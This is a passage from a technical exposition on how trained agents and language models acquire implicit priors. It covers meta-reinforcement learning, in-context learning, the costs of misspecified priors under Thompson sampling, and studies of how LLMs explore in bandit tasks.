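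When three-quarters of the balls were safe, participants at first overestimated the difference between the bags by about 9 percentage points, and at the end they still overestimated it by 7. By then they had drawn from the supposedly worse bag about 34 times on average. Vanlooy and colleagues suggest that people credited their choice of bag when they avoided a loss, although most balls in both bags were safe. In a separate experiment with 300 people, where balls either earned money or did nothing, the overestimate fell from 10 points to 4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The final overestimates, 7 and 4 points, are close, so this is only weak evidence that losses make false beliefs last longer.

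Showing learners the outcomes they have been avoiding can distinguish missing evidence from misread evidence. In the bee task, this was enough for most people to learn the full rule. Shen and colleagues' model predicts that forcing timid mice to spend time near the object would also speed up their switch to confident approaches, because mice in the model update correctly on what they experience. A mouse with a trapped prior would instead stay timid or become more so.

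## How does training give an agent a prior that nobody wrote down?

The model of the mice describes each animal's prior with six numbers, but nobody wrote those numbers into the mouse. An artificial agent can also have an implicit prior, and we can trace its origin because we know which tasks the agent trained on.

Suppose a designer builds a simulator to train a commuting agent. In every simulated task, the old road gets the agent to work on time on 60% of mornings, and the simulator draws the new road's on-time rate at random between 0% and 100%. The agent is a neural network that is not given the new road's rate and whose memory lasts for one task. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise its average reward over many tasks.

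If the agent tries the new road on the first morning of 6,000 tasks, it arrives on time in about 3,000. Good roads are overrepresented in those 3,000 tasks, so the new road succeeds again on the second morning in about 2,000 of them, or two-thirds. In the 3,000 tasks that began with a late arrival, it succeeds on the second morning in about 1,000, or one-third. Bayes' rule gives the same estimates for an agent with a uniform prior. To maximise its average reward, the network has to act as if it held those estimates, although it has never applied Bayes' rule explicitly.

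Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Training maximises

Σ P(θ) · E[total reward | θ],

where θ is the task and P(θ) is how often training presents it. Among all the tasks that produce a given history, each task occurs in proportion to its posterior probability, P(θ | history). The best response to every history is therefore the Bayes-optimal one, with the training distribution P(θ) as the prior.

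In the earlier calculation, trying the new road first increases the expected number of on-time arrivals over four mornings but not over three. Training therefore favours an agent that tries the new road if each task lasts four mornings, and one that never does if each lasts three. But the expected gain over four mornings is only 0.033 on-time arrivals, and detecting it reliably takes thousands of simulated tasks.

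The argument holds only if the agent has memory. Without it, the agent could not return to the old road after arriving late, so trying the new road would bring no benefit. The network must also be large enough to represent the best policy, and training must find that policy.

### Rewarding an agent or showing it the answer

The same tasks can produce a different agent if the designer trains it to copy experts. Suppose an expert knows each new road's true rate and takes the new road whenever that rate is above 0.6, which happens in 40% of tasks. On the first morning, the agent has no evidence about which kind of task it is in, so its best prediction is that the expert will take the new road with probability 40%. If the agent takes the new road at random with that same probability, it is doing Thompson sampling. Ortega and colleagues show that imitating such experts leads to Thompson sampling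 in general, while training on reward leads to the Bayes-optimal policy.

They also examined how a trained network stores what it has seen. They trained a small recurrent network, which updates an internal memory at each step, to predict flips of coins with unknown biases. The Bayesian solution needs only the numbers of heads and tails so far. The network's memory states, when reduced to two dimensions, formed a pattern much like a grid of those two counts. The memory played the same role as the commuter's (α, β), although the designers had not specified any counts.

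### RL² and variBAD

Two groups introduced this approach to reinforcement learning. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) called it deep meta-reinforcement learning, and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) takes its name from the method's two levels of learning. A slow algorithm changes the network's weights between tasks, but within a task the weights stay fixed and the network adapts only through its memory.

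At each step, an RL² agent receives its last action and reward, the current state and a signal for whether an episode has ended. It keeps its memory across all the episodes of one task and loses it when a new task begins. Its objective is the total reward over all those episodes, so a search that lowers reward in the first episode can be worthwhile if it raises reward in later ones. Duan and colleagues write that the task distribution "reflects the prior that we would like to distill into the agent".

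"RL²: Fast Reinforcement Learning via Slow Reinforcement Learning" tested RL² on bandits whose success rates were drawn from a uniform distribution, and gave the Bayesian methods that same distribution as their prior. The table shows average total rewards.

| Arms | Pulls | Greedy | Thompson sampling | Gittins index | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 6.6 | 5.7 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 100 | 77.1 | 76.7 | 82.8 | 83.5 |
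| 50 | 500 | 402.8 | 427.2 | 463.7 | 438.9 |

RL² could slightly outperform the Gittins index because the index is optimal for an endless discounted problem, not for a fixed number of pulls, and because Duan and colleagues had to approximate it. In the hardest case, RL² performed much worse than the index. When the researchers trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins method, it matched that method's performance, so the network was capable of the better policy but training on rewards had not produced it. An agent can therefore explore badly even when its training distribution is exactly right, and an observer might wrongly blame its prior.

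*VariBAD* (Zintgraf, Shiarlis and colleagues, 2019) adds a separate component that represents the agent's beliefs, which RL² lacks. A recurrent encoder summarises the agent's experience as a probability distribution over a few numbers that describe the task. During training, a second network uses these numbers to predict the states and rewards of the whole task, including steps the agent has not yet taken. This trains the encoder to keep information that helps predict the environment. A policy network chooses actions from the current state and the encoder's distribution, so its choices can depend on how uncertain the agent is, much as a Bayes-adaptive agent plans with its hyperstate.

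The designers do write down one prior here, a standard normal distribution over the numbers that describe an environment. But training determines which environments those numbers describe, so the agent's expectations about the world still come from its training tasks.

Zintgraf and colleagues tested variBAD on a grid with a hidden goal, giving it several attempts of 15 steps each. A Bayes-optimal agent systematically searches the squares where the goal could be. From the second attempt on, it performs as well as an agent that knew the goal from the start. VariBAD reached that level on the third attempt. Posterior sampling needed six attempts because it repeatedly picked one possible goal and walked to it, often crossing squares it had already checked.

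### How close do trained agents come?

In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested the theory on ten prediction tasks and four two-armed bandits, for all of which they could calculate the Bayes-optimal solution. They trained ten networks for each task, with episodes of 20 steps. The networks' predictions and rewards were almost indistinguishable from the Bayes-optimal ones, and all the training runs converged towards the same behaviour.

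The researchers then compared the two agents' internal states. They trained a separate network to translate each memory state of the trained agent into a state of the Bayes-optimal agent, and the translated state almost always led to the same output. Translation in the other direction was less accurate, probably because the trained network stores unnecessary detail. A Bayesian predictor is in the same state after heads-tails-heads as after tails-heads-heads, but the network may be in two different states, so the single Bayesian state has no unique translation.

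The comparison of memory states is weaker evidence than it seems, because in the bandit tasks even untrained networks had states that translated well. This is probably because a large random network gives almost every history its own state. The match in behaviour is more convincing, but it comes from small problems. Mikulik and colleagues caution that in complex tasks the optimal policy may be beyond the network's capacity, or training may not reach it.

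### Learning not to learn

Training can also produce an agent that never experiments, and this may be the right result. Lange and Sprekeler (2020), in *Learning Not to Learn*, studied a two-armed bandit problem with T pulls. One arm always pays 0. The other has an average reward μ, drawn for each task from a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σ_p. Its individual rewards vary around μ with standard deviation σ_l.

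A larger σ_p makes it more likely that the uncertain arm is worth having, and a larger σ_l makes it harder to find out. The agent pulls the uncertain arm n times and then estimates μ as

μ̂ = (−1/σ_p² + n·r̄/σ_l²) / (1/σ_p² + n/σ_l²),

where r̄ is the average reward it received. If μ̂ is above zero, it keeps pulling that arm, and otherwise it switches to the safe one. With σ_p = σ_l = 1 and two trial pulls, for example, it stays with the uncertain arm if those pulls averaged more than 0.5.

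The best number of trial pulls is

n* = argmax over n of {−n + (T − n) · E[μ · P(μ̂ > 0 | μ)]}.

The first term is the expected loss from the trials, which is 1 per trial on average. The second is the expected reward from the remaining pulls. The table gives the solution for σ_p = 1.

| Pulls T | Noise σ_l | Best number of trial pulls | Expected total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0 | 2 | 2.3 |
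| 100 | 1.5 | 3 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 14 | 49.8 |

As the noise grows, the agent at first needs more trials. Then, between σ_l = 1.5 and 1.6, the best number of trials drops from three to zero. The uncertain arm is still better in 16% of tasks, and an agent that could learn μ without testing the arm would gain 8.3 on average over a hundred pulls. But the reward the agent would lose by testing the arm is now larger than what it would gain from the results. With a thousand pulls, exploring is clearly worthwhile again, so the noise level at which the agent should stop exploring changes with its lifetime.

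The formula assumes that the agent fixes n in advance. An agent that could stop after one bad result would lose less by exploring, so it should still explore when the noise is somewhat higher.

Lange and Sprekeler trained RL² networks on many combinations of σ_p and σ_l and counted how often each network pulled the uncertain arm when it was the worse one. The networks reproduced both the boundary and its shift with lifetime. Networks on one side of the boundary explored, while those on the other always took the safe arm, even in tasks where the uncertain arm was better. An observer might think the second group had a dogmatic prior, although their behaviour was right for the tasks they had trained on.

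Near the boundary, chance also affected whether a network explored. The researchers trained 1,000 networks with T = 100 on tasks where exploring was slightly better. The networks differed only in their random starting weights, yet one group explored and the other never did. Further from the boundary, all 1,000 behaved alike.

The row with σ_l = 1.5 helps to explain the split. The expected total is 0 with no trial pulls, −0.22 with one, 0.17 with two and 0.18 with three. Training improves a network in small steps, so a network that has drifted towards few trial pulls may get stuck at none, because it would have to accept a lower total before reaching a higher one. Two agents with the same training tasks, and therefore the same prior according to the theory, can end up behaving differently, with one running experiments and the other avoiding them.

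Lange and Sprekeler found a similar effect of lifetime in a maze with three rewards. The smallest was always in the same place, the middle one could be in any of five places and the largest in any of eleven. Agents trained with short lifetimes went straight to the small reward every time. Those with longer lifetimes searched for the middle one, and those with the longest searched for the largest. Agents performed worse per step the more their lifetime at test time differed from the one in training, so training had given them a horizon as well as a prior.

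### Learning from recorded behaviour

RL² and variBAD learn by acting in their training tasks. Other methods train on records of what another agent did, generally using a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. A transformer makes its predictions from a long input called its *context*. *In-context reinforcement learning* puts earlier actions and rewards in the context, and the model improves as this record grows, without any change to its weights.

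*In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (Laskin, Wang and colleagues, 2022) records the whole history of an ordinary learning algorithm as it learns each of many separate tasks, then trains a transformer to predict the next action from the history so far. Because behaviour improves over each history, an accurate prediction is usually a slightly better action than the recent ones. In a new task, the transformer adds its own actions and rewards to its context and keeps improving.

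The context has to be long enough to show this progress. In one set of maze tasks, the transformer needed two to four episodes in its context to learn a near-optimal method. The recordings also have to show an agent learning. When Laskin and colleagues trained the same model only on experts' behaviour, it failed to explore in most settings, because an expert who already knows the goal's location never searches for it.

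One of their experiments suggests that the transformer inherits the expectations of the algorithm it copies. In a ten-armed bandit, the reward was usually on the odd-numbered arms during training and on the even-numbered arms during testing. RL² and Algorithm Distillation both did well on tasks like those in training. On the reversed tasks, Algorithm Distillation did nearly as well as the upper-confidence-bound algorithm it had copied, and RL² did worse. This is probably because RL² had learned to expect good arms to be odd-numbered, an expectation that helps in training and that the copied algorithm lacks.

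*Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation* (2026) describes the source algorithm as a function from a history to action probabilities. If the transformer's context contains the whole history, its best prediction is that function's output, regardless of how common each task was in training. With a shorter context, the transformer has to infer the missing part of the history, and the task distribution can influence what it infers.

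*Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which is trained on examples of the best action instead of on learning histories. During training, the transformer receives a state and a set of recorded actions and rewards from a random task, and learns to predict the best action in that state. In a new task, it starts with an empty record, draws each action from its predicted probabilities and adds the result to the record.

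Nobody trains this model to explore, but it does so for the same reason as the agent that copied expert commuters. Given data D, the ideal prediction for an action is

P(action | D) = Σ P(θ | D) · P(action is best in θ),

which is the posterior probability that the action is best. Drawing actions with these probabilities is Thompson sampling, and *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026) interprets the method in the same way.

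Lee and colleagues proved that the model's behaviour matches posterior sampling exactly if the model fits its training distribution perfectly and that distribution covers the situations the model will face. Whoever collected the recorded data must also have chosen actions using only what they had observed. In tasks with several steps, the model must also take into account the actions it has already chosen in the current episode, so that it keeps following one hypothesis. The practical version omits this, so the equivalence is approximate for such tasks.

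In bandits with five arms, the transformer's regret was about the same as that of Thompson sampling and an upper-confidence-bound rule. In another test, the arms' rewards followed a hidden linear pattern, so one arm's result gave information about others. The recorded data came from a Thompson sampler that ignored the pattern. The transformer still learned to use the pattern, because the correct answers depended on it, and did much better than the sampler. *Transformers as Decision Makers* (2023), which treats this method as a special case of a broader framework, calls the distribution over tasks the "environment prior".

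The condition about inside knowledge matters in practice. Lee and colleagues trained a second model on records that contained extra examples of the best action, as if experts had contributed some of the data. In those records, an arm's popularity is evidence that it is good. The second model was more conservative than the first and behaved like a rule that avoids poorly tested arms.

| Method | What it learns from | Where its expectations come from | Resulting decision rule |
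|---|---|---|---|
| RL², variBAD | Reward over a whole task | The training tasks | Close to Bayes-optimal for the training lifetime |
| Algorithm Distillation | Recorded learning histories | Mainly the source algorithm | Close to that of the source |
| Decision-Pretrained Transformer | The best action in each task | The training tasks and their answers | Posterior sampling |

The decision rule can matter as much as the prior when there are traps. Suppose all three methods train on the two-arm problem in which the new arm is good in 5% of tasks and a trap in 10%, with a hundred pulls per task. A fully successful RL² agent would never pull the new arm. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer would almost certainly pull it at some point, like any Thompson sampler, and so would a transformer that copied UCB1. A designer who wants a cautious agent therefore has to choose the training signal as well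 as the tasks.

### The case for an implicit prior in language models

An agent can acquire a prior even if nobody chooses a set of tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a predictor with limited memory and a single endless stream of data. Its memory must eventually keep returning to some earlier state. Each return in effect starts a new task, because the memory is the same but the hidden state of the world may differ. Training on a long enough stretch of the stream then resembles training on many tasks. The designer cannot easily control what the predictor learns this way, and Ortega and colleagues call this an open problem in AI safety.

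Language models first learn to predict text, and text resembles a large collection of tasks. Each document has a subject, an author and a purpose that the model must infer from the words so far. By the argument above, an ideal predictor would behave as if it had a prior over kinds of document and updated it while reading.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) tested how language models predict flips of biased coins. Before seeing any flips, the models often expected one side to come up more than the other. As flips accumulated in the context, the models' predictions broadly followed Bayes' rule, and the flips outweighed explicit statements about the coin's bias. Most of the remaining errors came from poor starting expectations rather than faulty updating, which is what we would expect from a model with an implicit, misspecified prior.

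Networks trained on artificial data sampled from a chosen prior give further support, because their designers know the right answer. *Position* (2025), a paper on these networks, cites evidence that they can make Bayesian predictions for many priors. Their uncertainty shrinks slightly too much over the first few steps, then changes as it should.

### The case against

A Bayesian's forecasts have the martingale property from the proof about product reviews. Her current forecast equals the average of her possible next forecasts, weighted by their probabilities. If she gives heads a 60% chance, her forecast could rise to 70% after heads and fall to 45% after tails, since 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 45% = 60%. If it fell only to 55% after tails, the average would be 64%, and no prior could produce those forecasts.

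Falck and colleagues (2024) tested for this property in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* by having a model generate further data and checking whether its average forecast stayed the same. According to *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), the forecasts of GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral-7B drifted consistently, especially on longer sequences. The 2025 paper concludes that transformers can learn to be Bayesian predictors in suitable training environments, but are not inherently Bayesian.

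In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) objected that the earlier tests used artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. They asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, to answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its previous answers in view. Its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Showing the model a few of its own independently generated answers at the start removed most of the drift, and so did additional training that penalised inconsistency.

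This result only partly supports the Bayesian reading. As Kim and colleagues acknowledge, a stable average is necessary for the martingale property but does not prove it. A model that repeated its recent answers would also produce a stable average. The early drift also matters for exploration, because an agent usually decides whether to run its first experiment when its context contains little evidence. Overall, the studies support an approximate prior that is useful for describing predictions in some tasks, but not the stronger idea that a single coherent set of probabilities underlies everything a model does.

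### From predicting text to choosing actions

All these tests concern prediction. Even a model with a coherent prior over documents might not plan experiments, because training by imitation and training by reward lead to different decision rules. Text is mostly a record of what people did, and many of the writers already knew the answer. Such data violates Lee and colleagues' condition about inside knowledge, and much of it resembles the expert recordings from which Laskin and colleagues' model failed to learn to explore.

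A model that has learned to treat other people's actions as evidence may wrongly treat its own actions the same way, and become more confident without having tested anything. If a repair log shows that an engineer restarted server A, a reader can infer that server A was probably at fault, since the engineer may have had reasons that aren't in the log. But if a model writes that it will restart server A, this is no evidence about the server. In Ortega and colleagues' derivation of Thompson sampling, the agent must update on the results of its actions but not on the fact that it chose them.

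Later training on rewards brings language models closer to RL². During a long task, a model's context serves as its memory of earlier actions and their results. If training rewards success over the whole task, it also rewards experiments that help later in that task. The training tasks then influence the model's expectations, and their length influences its horizon. Researchers have begun to use this approach deliberately, for example in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) and, with bandit problems, in *When Greedy Wins* (2025).

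The theory describes what this training would produce if it fully succeeded. Lange and Sprekeler's networks did not reach that result in a two-armed bandit problem, and a language model also has habits learned from text. A model may decline an experiment because it expects to gain little from it, because it has learned to plan over a short horizon, or because it is imitating people who had no need to test anything.

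Changing the number of remaining decisions can help separate these explanations. A larger number can lead a Bayes-adaptive agent to try an uncertain arm it would otherwise refuse, but it does not affect the choices of a greedy agent or a Thompson sampler. If a model's first choice also stays the same, we can infer little from its behaviour about how valuable it expects the information to be.

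## What happens when the training tasks differ from the real one?

Training on many tasks gives an agent a prior that matches those tasks, so the prior is misspecified if the real tasks come from a different distribution. The resulting loss depends on how far apart the two distributions are, and even more on whether the agent's choices produce the evidence that would correct the prior.

### How much can a wrong prior cost?

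The *total variation distance* between two priors is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. Suppose a new arm is good in 10% of real tasks and 9% of training tasks. If the tasks are otherwise alike, the distance between the two priors is 0.01.

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared two agents that use Thompson sampling, one with the correct prior and one with a prior at distance ε from it. They proved that over T steps the agents' expected total rewards differ by at most

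2T²εB,

where B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst arms.

The bound contains T² because the horizon T enters it twice. At each step, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with an average probability of at most 2ε, so the chance that the two agents ever choose differently is at most 2εT. Once they do, their rewards may differ by up to B on each of the T steps. The table gives some values for B = 1.

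| Steps T | Distance ε | Bound on the loss | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.01 | 2 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.001 | 20 | 100 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 200 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 2,000 | 1,000 |

In the last two rows the bound is uninformative, because no agent can lose more than B per step anyway. This happens whenever the error ε is at least 1/(2T), which is only half a percentage point for a hundred steps.

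The bound is nevertheless close to the best possible. Simchowitz and colleagues constructed pairs of priors for which the loss is about T²ε/2, a quarter of the upper limit. Their construction requires a long horizon, far more arms than steps, and an ε far below 1/T. In an ordinary problem with a few arms, the same error may cause a much smaller loss.

A Bayes-optimal planner has a better guarantee. Rimon, Tamar and Adler (2022) proved in *Meta Reinforcement Learning with Finite Training Tasks* that its loss grows at most in proportion to T. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the loss is at most 4Tε, which is 0.4 instead of 20 for a hundred steps and ε = 0.001. This limit holds because replacing one prior with the other changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most 2Tε. The planner can therefore overrate its chosen policy and underrate the truly best one by at most 2Tε each,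 for a total of 4Tε. The argument does not cover Thompson sampling, which does not choose the policy with the highest expected reward.

### An arm the agent never tries

These limits are useful only for small errors. In *Active Exploration via Autoregressive Generation of Missing Data*, Cai, Namkoong and colleagues (2024) train models to predict each arm's outcomes from records of earlier tasks, then use the predictions for Thompson sampling. They illustrate the effect of a large error with an example in which the model has learned a prior that is too pessimistic.

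Each arm is labeled "safe" or "risky". A safe arm gives a reward of 1 half the time and 0 otherwise. In real tasks, a risky arm's chance of giving a reward of 1 is equally likely to be 3/4 or 1/4. The learned model, however, assigns a probability of only 1/T² to a chance of 3/4.

Suppose a task has one arm of each kind. Thompson sampling tries the risky arm only when it draws the better case for that arm, so the chance that it ever tries it over T steps is at most 1/T. While it stays with the safe arm, it learns nothing about the risky one. The risky arm is better in half of all such tasks, and the agent then loses 1/4 per step, so its average loss over all such tasks is 1/8 per step.

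| Steps T | Chance of ever trying the risky arm | Average total loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | about 12 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | about 125 |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | about 1,250 |

A simple experiment would avoid most of this loss. An agent that tried the risky arm 21 times and kept it only if most trials succeeded would lose about 4 on average over a thousand steps. A Bayes-optimal planner with the pessimistic prior would not run this experiment either, because it would expect almost no benefit.

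The same mistake hardly matters to a learner that only watches and sees every outcome. With T = 1,000, the learned odds against the better case are about a million to one. Each success triples the odds in favour of the better case, and each failure divides them by three. If the arm really is good, the learner needs 26 outcomes on average before the odds favour the truth. Over all 1,000 outcomes, the mistake raises its average log loss by at most 0.006, compared with a log loss of 0.69 for predicting a fair coin toss. A designer who checked the model only by its average accuracy on recorded outcomes could easily miss an error that makes the acting agent lose a quarter of a point at every step.

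Proofs show that Thompson sampling eventually overcomes any fixed prior that does not rule out the truth. Cai and colleagues explain that these proofs don't cover their example because they keep the problem fixed as the horizon grows, whereas the prior in the example becomes more pessimistic. If the probability stayed at one in a million, the agent would eventually try the risky arm, after a million steps on average.

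In *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, Liu and Li (2015) calculated how worst-case regret depends on p, the probability that the prior gives to the true hypothesis. For two arms and two hypotheses, this regret is on the order of √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1. Reducing p from 1% to 0.01% therefore makes the worst-case regret ten times larger. Their hardest problem for an agent with a poor prior also has a familiar arm with an average reward of 1/2 and a slightly better arm that the agent underrates.

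Cai and colleagues also proved a bound in which the extra loss per step does not grow with T. It uses the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is the logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the learned one, averaged under the true prior. If the learned model gave the better case a probability of 40% instead of 50%, this error would add at most 0.1 per step to the usual limit on regret, however long the task lasted. If it gave that case a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be so large that this bound would give no useful limit either.

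### Why optimism usually costs less

Now suppose the model makes the opposite mistake and gives the better case a probability of 1 − 1/T². The total variation distance from the true prior is the same as before, and so is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. But the loss is much smaller, because the agent now tries the risky arm and sees the results.

With T = 1,000, an optimistic agent facing a bad risky arm needs 26 trials on average before it considers the arm more likely to be bad than good. It loses 6.5 in expected reward on those trials, and afterwards it tries the arm less and less often. If the arm is good, the optimistic agent loses almost nothing. The pessimistic agent loses nothing when the arm is bad but about 250 when it is good.

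Optimism wastes many trials when there are many bad options. If a task had a thousand steps and a thousand risky arms, all bad, an agent that needed 26 trials to give up on each arm would try fewer than forty of them. A pessimistic prior is very useful here if it is right. Cai and colleagues point out that, over T steps, Thompson sampling chooses an action less than once on average if its prior probability of being the best is below 1/T. This lets a news site with thousands of articles ignore most of them, but the site may also never show a good article whose prior probability is wrongly low. Optimism also works better when mistakes are reversible, since an optimistic agent may not survive 26 trials of an action that can do permanent harm.

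A prior can be pessimistic even when it looks neutral. Zhang (2021), in *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits and Reinforcement Learning*, describes N hypotheses with equal prior probabilities. All of them predict an average reward of 0.5 from arm 1. The true one predicts 1 from arm 2, while the others predict less than 0.5. Pulling arm 1 doesn't help distinguish between the hypotheses, so until Thompson sampling first tries arm 2, it has a 1/N chance of doing so in each round. With a thousand hypotheses and a thousand rounds, there is a 37% chance that it never tries arm 2, and those runs alone add about 184 to the expected loss.

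Zhang's remedy makes the algorithm optimistic. At each round, it gives extra weight to hypotheses that predict a high reward from their best action, even if the data do not favour them. In this example, the loss then grows only in proportion to √T. Li, Zhao and Gu (2026) proved in *High-Probability Regret Bounds for Feel-Good Thompson Sampling* that the method also has low regret with high probability, not just on average. Their bounds depend on the prior probability near the truth, p, only through its logarithm. If p is one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 14, whereas the factor 1/√p in Liu and Li's result is 1,000.

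These guarantees assume that the agent can sample accurately from its adjusted posterior. *Feel-Good Thompson Sampling for Contextual Bandits* (Anand and Liaw, 2025) found in tests on eleven benchmarks that a larger optimism bonus helped when the samples were accurate but hurt when sampling noise dominated.

### Too few training tasks

A learned prior can be wrong even if the training tasks come from the right distribution, because there may be too few of them. Suppose 5% of real tasks contain a good risky arm. There is a 36% chance that none of 20 training tasks contains one, and a 13% chance that none of 40 does. If none does, an agent that treats its training tasks as a complete list of possible tasks will give such an arm a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

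Rimon and colleagues studied this with an agent that must find a goal hidden on a half-circle. A Bayes-optimal agent searches along the arc. An agent trained on ten goals can do well in training by checking just those ten places, but it may miss a goal between them.

Their solution is *kernel density estimation*, which spreads the probability of each training task over similar tasks. If a single number x describes a task and the training tasks are X₁ to X_n, the estimated prior is

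f̂(x) = (1/(nh)) · Σ K((x − X_i)/h),

where K is usually a bell curve and h sets its width. If h is too small, gaps remain between the training tasks. If h is too large, the estimate blurs real differences in how common the tasks are.

With the best width and a prior that varies smoothly, the bound on the planner's loss shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/(2+d)), where d is the number of dimensions needed to describe a task. Halving the bound takes about eight times as many training tasks in one dimension and about 4,000 times as many in ten, so it helps to first find a description with fewer dimensions. For example, a goal on the half-circle has two coordinates, but its position along the arc is enough to identify it.

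Rimon and colleagues added this method to variBAD, the agent from the previous section whose encoder summarises its experience as a few numbers. They estimated a density over those numbers, drew new points from it and used variBAD's predictions to simulate the corresponding tasks. The agent then trained on these "dream" tasks as well as the real ones. The researchers tested it on 50 goals it had not seen in training.

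| Training goals | Effect of adding dream tasks |
|---|---|
| 10 | None: both versions failed to generalise |
| 20 | Higher return |
| 30 | Higher return |
| 40 | None: ordinary variBAD was already near-optimal |

Rimon and colleagues call the improvement modest. Averaging existing tasks to create new ones worked less well, perhaps because the average of two points on a half-circle lies inside it, where there are never goals.

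Density estimation can fill the gaps between training tasks, but it can't reveal a region that no training tasks came from. If every training goal were on the left half of the arc, the estimate would give the far right almost no probability. The theorem does not cover this case, because it assumes that training and test tasks come from the same distribution.

The agent may also need to learn how the arms' rewards vary together. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, each task had six arms and ten pulls. An agent that learned only the arms' average rewards levelled off well below the performance of one that knew the true prior. An agent that also learned how the rewards varied together came close to that performance after 5,000 exploratory tasks.

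*Prior-Aligned Meta-RL* (Zhou, Chen and Chen, 2025) extends this approach to tasks with several steps. Its algorithm widens the learned prior so that chance similarities among a few early tasks do not make the agent too certain. If the prior's spread is known, then after about H² tasks the paper's bounds are better than those for an agent that ignores earlier tasks, where H is the number of steps in an episode. If the agent must learn the spread too, this takes about N²H² tasks, where N is the number of episodes per task. With ten steps and twenty episodes, that is 100 tasks in the first case and 40,000 in the second, ignoring constants and logarithms. These figures come from worst-case bounds. In a simulated recommendation task, after a brief period of exploration, both versions performed close to an agent with the true prior.

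### Priors over network weights

In the examples so far, the prior was about something a person could name, such as the position of a goal. In *Bayesian deep Q-learning*, designers instead put a prior on the weights of a neural network that predicts the total future reward of each action. The agent explores because it is uncertain about these weights. But a single weight has no obvious meaning, so designers can't easily turn their expectations about a game into probabilities for it. They usually choose a normal distribution because it is convenient.

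van der Vaart, Yorke-Smith and Spaan (2025), in *Priors Matter*, found evidence that this choice is a poor one. They tested an agent that used Thompson sampling on MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games. It scored higher when they artificially sharpened its posterior, which made it more certain than Bayes' rule justified. In theory, sharpening should not help if the assumptions behind the posterior are right. It even helped in Deep Sea, a task designed to require exploration, although there the agent still had some variety because it used an ensemble of networks.

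The researchers then trained ordinary Q-learning networks on 18 tasks from a wider benchmark that includes the MinAtar games, and examined the weights. Extreme weights were more common than in a normal distribution. A Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, fitted much better. Replacing the normal prior with a Laplace prior raised the Bayesian agent's scores on MinAtar, even though the researchers had tuned the agent's other settings for the normal prior.

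A prior fitted to the trained weights of each layer did better still, even though the researchers fitted it without weights from MinAtar games. In three of the games, it almost removed the advantage of sharpening the posterior. This suggests that a prior learned on some tasks can be useful on others if it describes something they share, in this case the typical spread of a network's weights.

Better priors made little difference to agents that used only the best-fitting weights. The improvement therefore seems to depend on how the agent represents its uncertainty. But the experiments measured game scores, not which actions the agents tried, so they do not show how much of the improvement came from better exploration.

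Making another assumption more realistic hurt performance. The agent also assumed that its prediction errors were normally distributed, which statistical tests rejected in every environment. When van der Vaart and colleagues replaced the normal distribution with one fitted to a trained agent's errors, scores fell well below those of agents with only the learned prior, and in one game the agent learned nothing. They suggest that the fitted distribution's sharp peak made training unstable, because errors are much larger early in training than at the end.

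## Do language models explore less when they think they know the answer?

The names of the arms don't matter in an ordinary bandit problem. But a language model reads the names, and its training on text leads it to expect more from a button labeled "excellent" than from one labeled "awful" before it has pressed either. Some models explore much less when they have such expectations.

The first large test of exploration by language models, *Can large language models explore in-context?*, gave them no clues about which option was best. It had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 choose repeatedly among five buttons, one of which paid off 60% of the time and the others 40%. Across many versions of the prompt, only GPT-4 explored adequately, and only when the prompt included a hint to explore, a running summary of each button's average and an instruction to reason step by step. With the plainest prompt,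 GPT-4 stopped choosing the best button altogether in more than 60% of runs, as a greedy agent often does. Some other combinations of model and prompt failed because the model chose all the buttons about equally often and never settled on one.

In *Exploration with Foundation Models*, Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025) told GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Gemini 1.5 to maximise reward either "by pulling" the best arm or "by finding out" which arm was best. The models explored much better with the second wording, whereas with the first they often committed early to an inferior arm.

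Some later models don't need the hint, at least on easy problems. But their exploration can still collapse when the names of the arms suggest an answer.

### Changing only the names

In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) had OLMo-3.1-32B, Qwen3-32B and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite choose among three arms for ten turns. None of these models was among the strongest of 2026. In the main version, the arms always gave 75, 50 and 25 points. Some prompts made the model a farmer choosing a field, others had it recommend clothes to a shopper, and others openly described a bandit problem.

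The researchers used four kinds of label:

- random strings, such as "f4tjo5"
- ranks, from "Highest Reward" to "Lowest Reward"
- words of praise or blame, such as "excellent" and "awful"
- descriptions that call for knowledge of the world, such as "Productive Grassland" and "Arid Desert"

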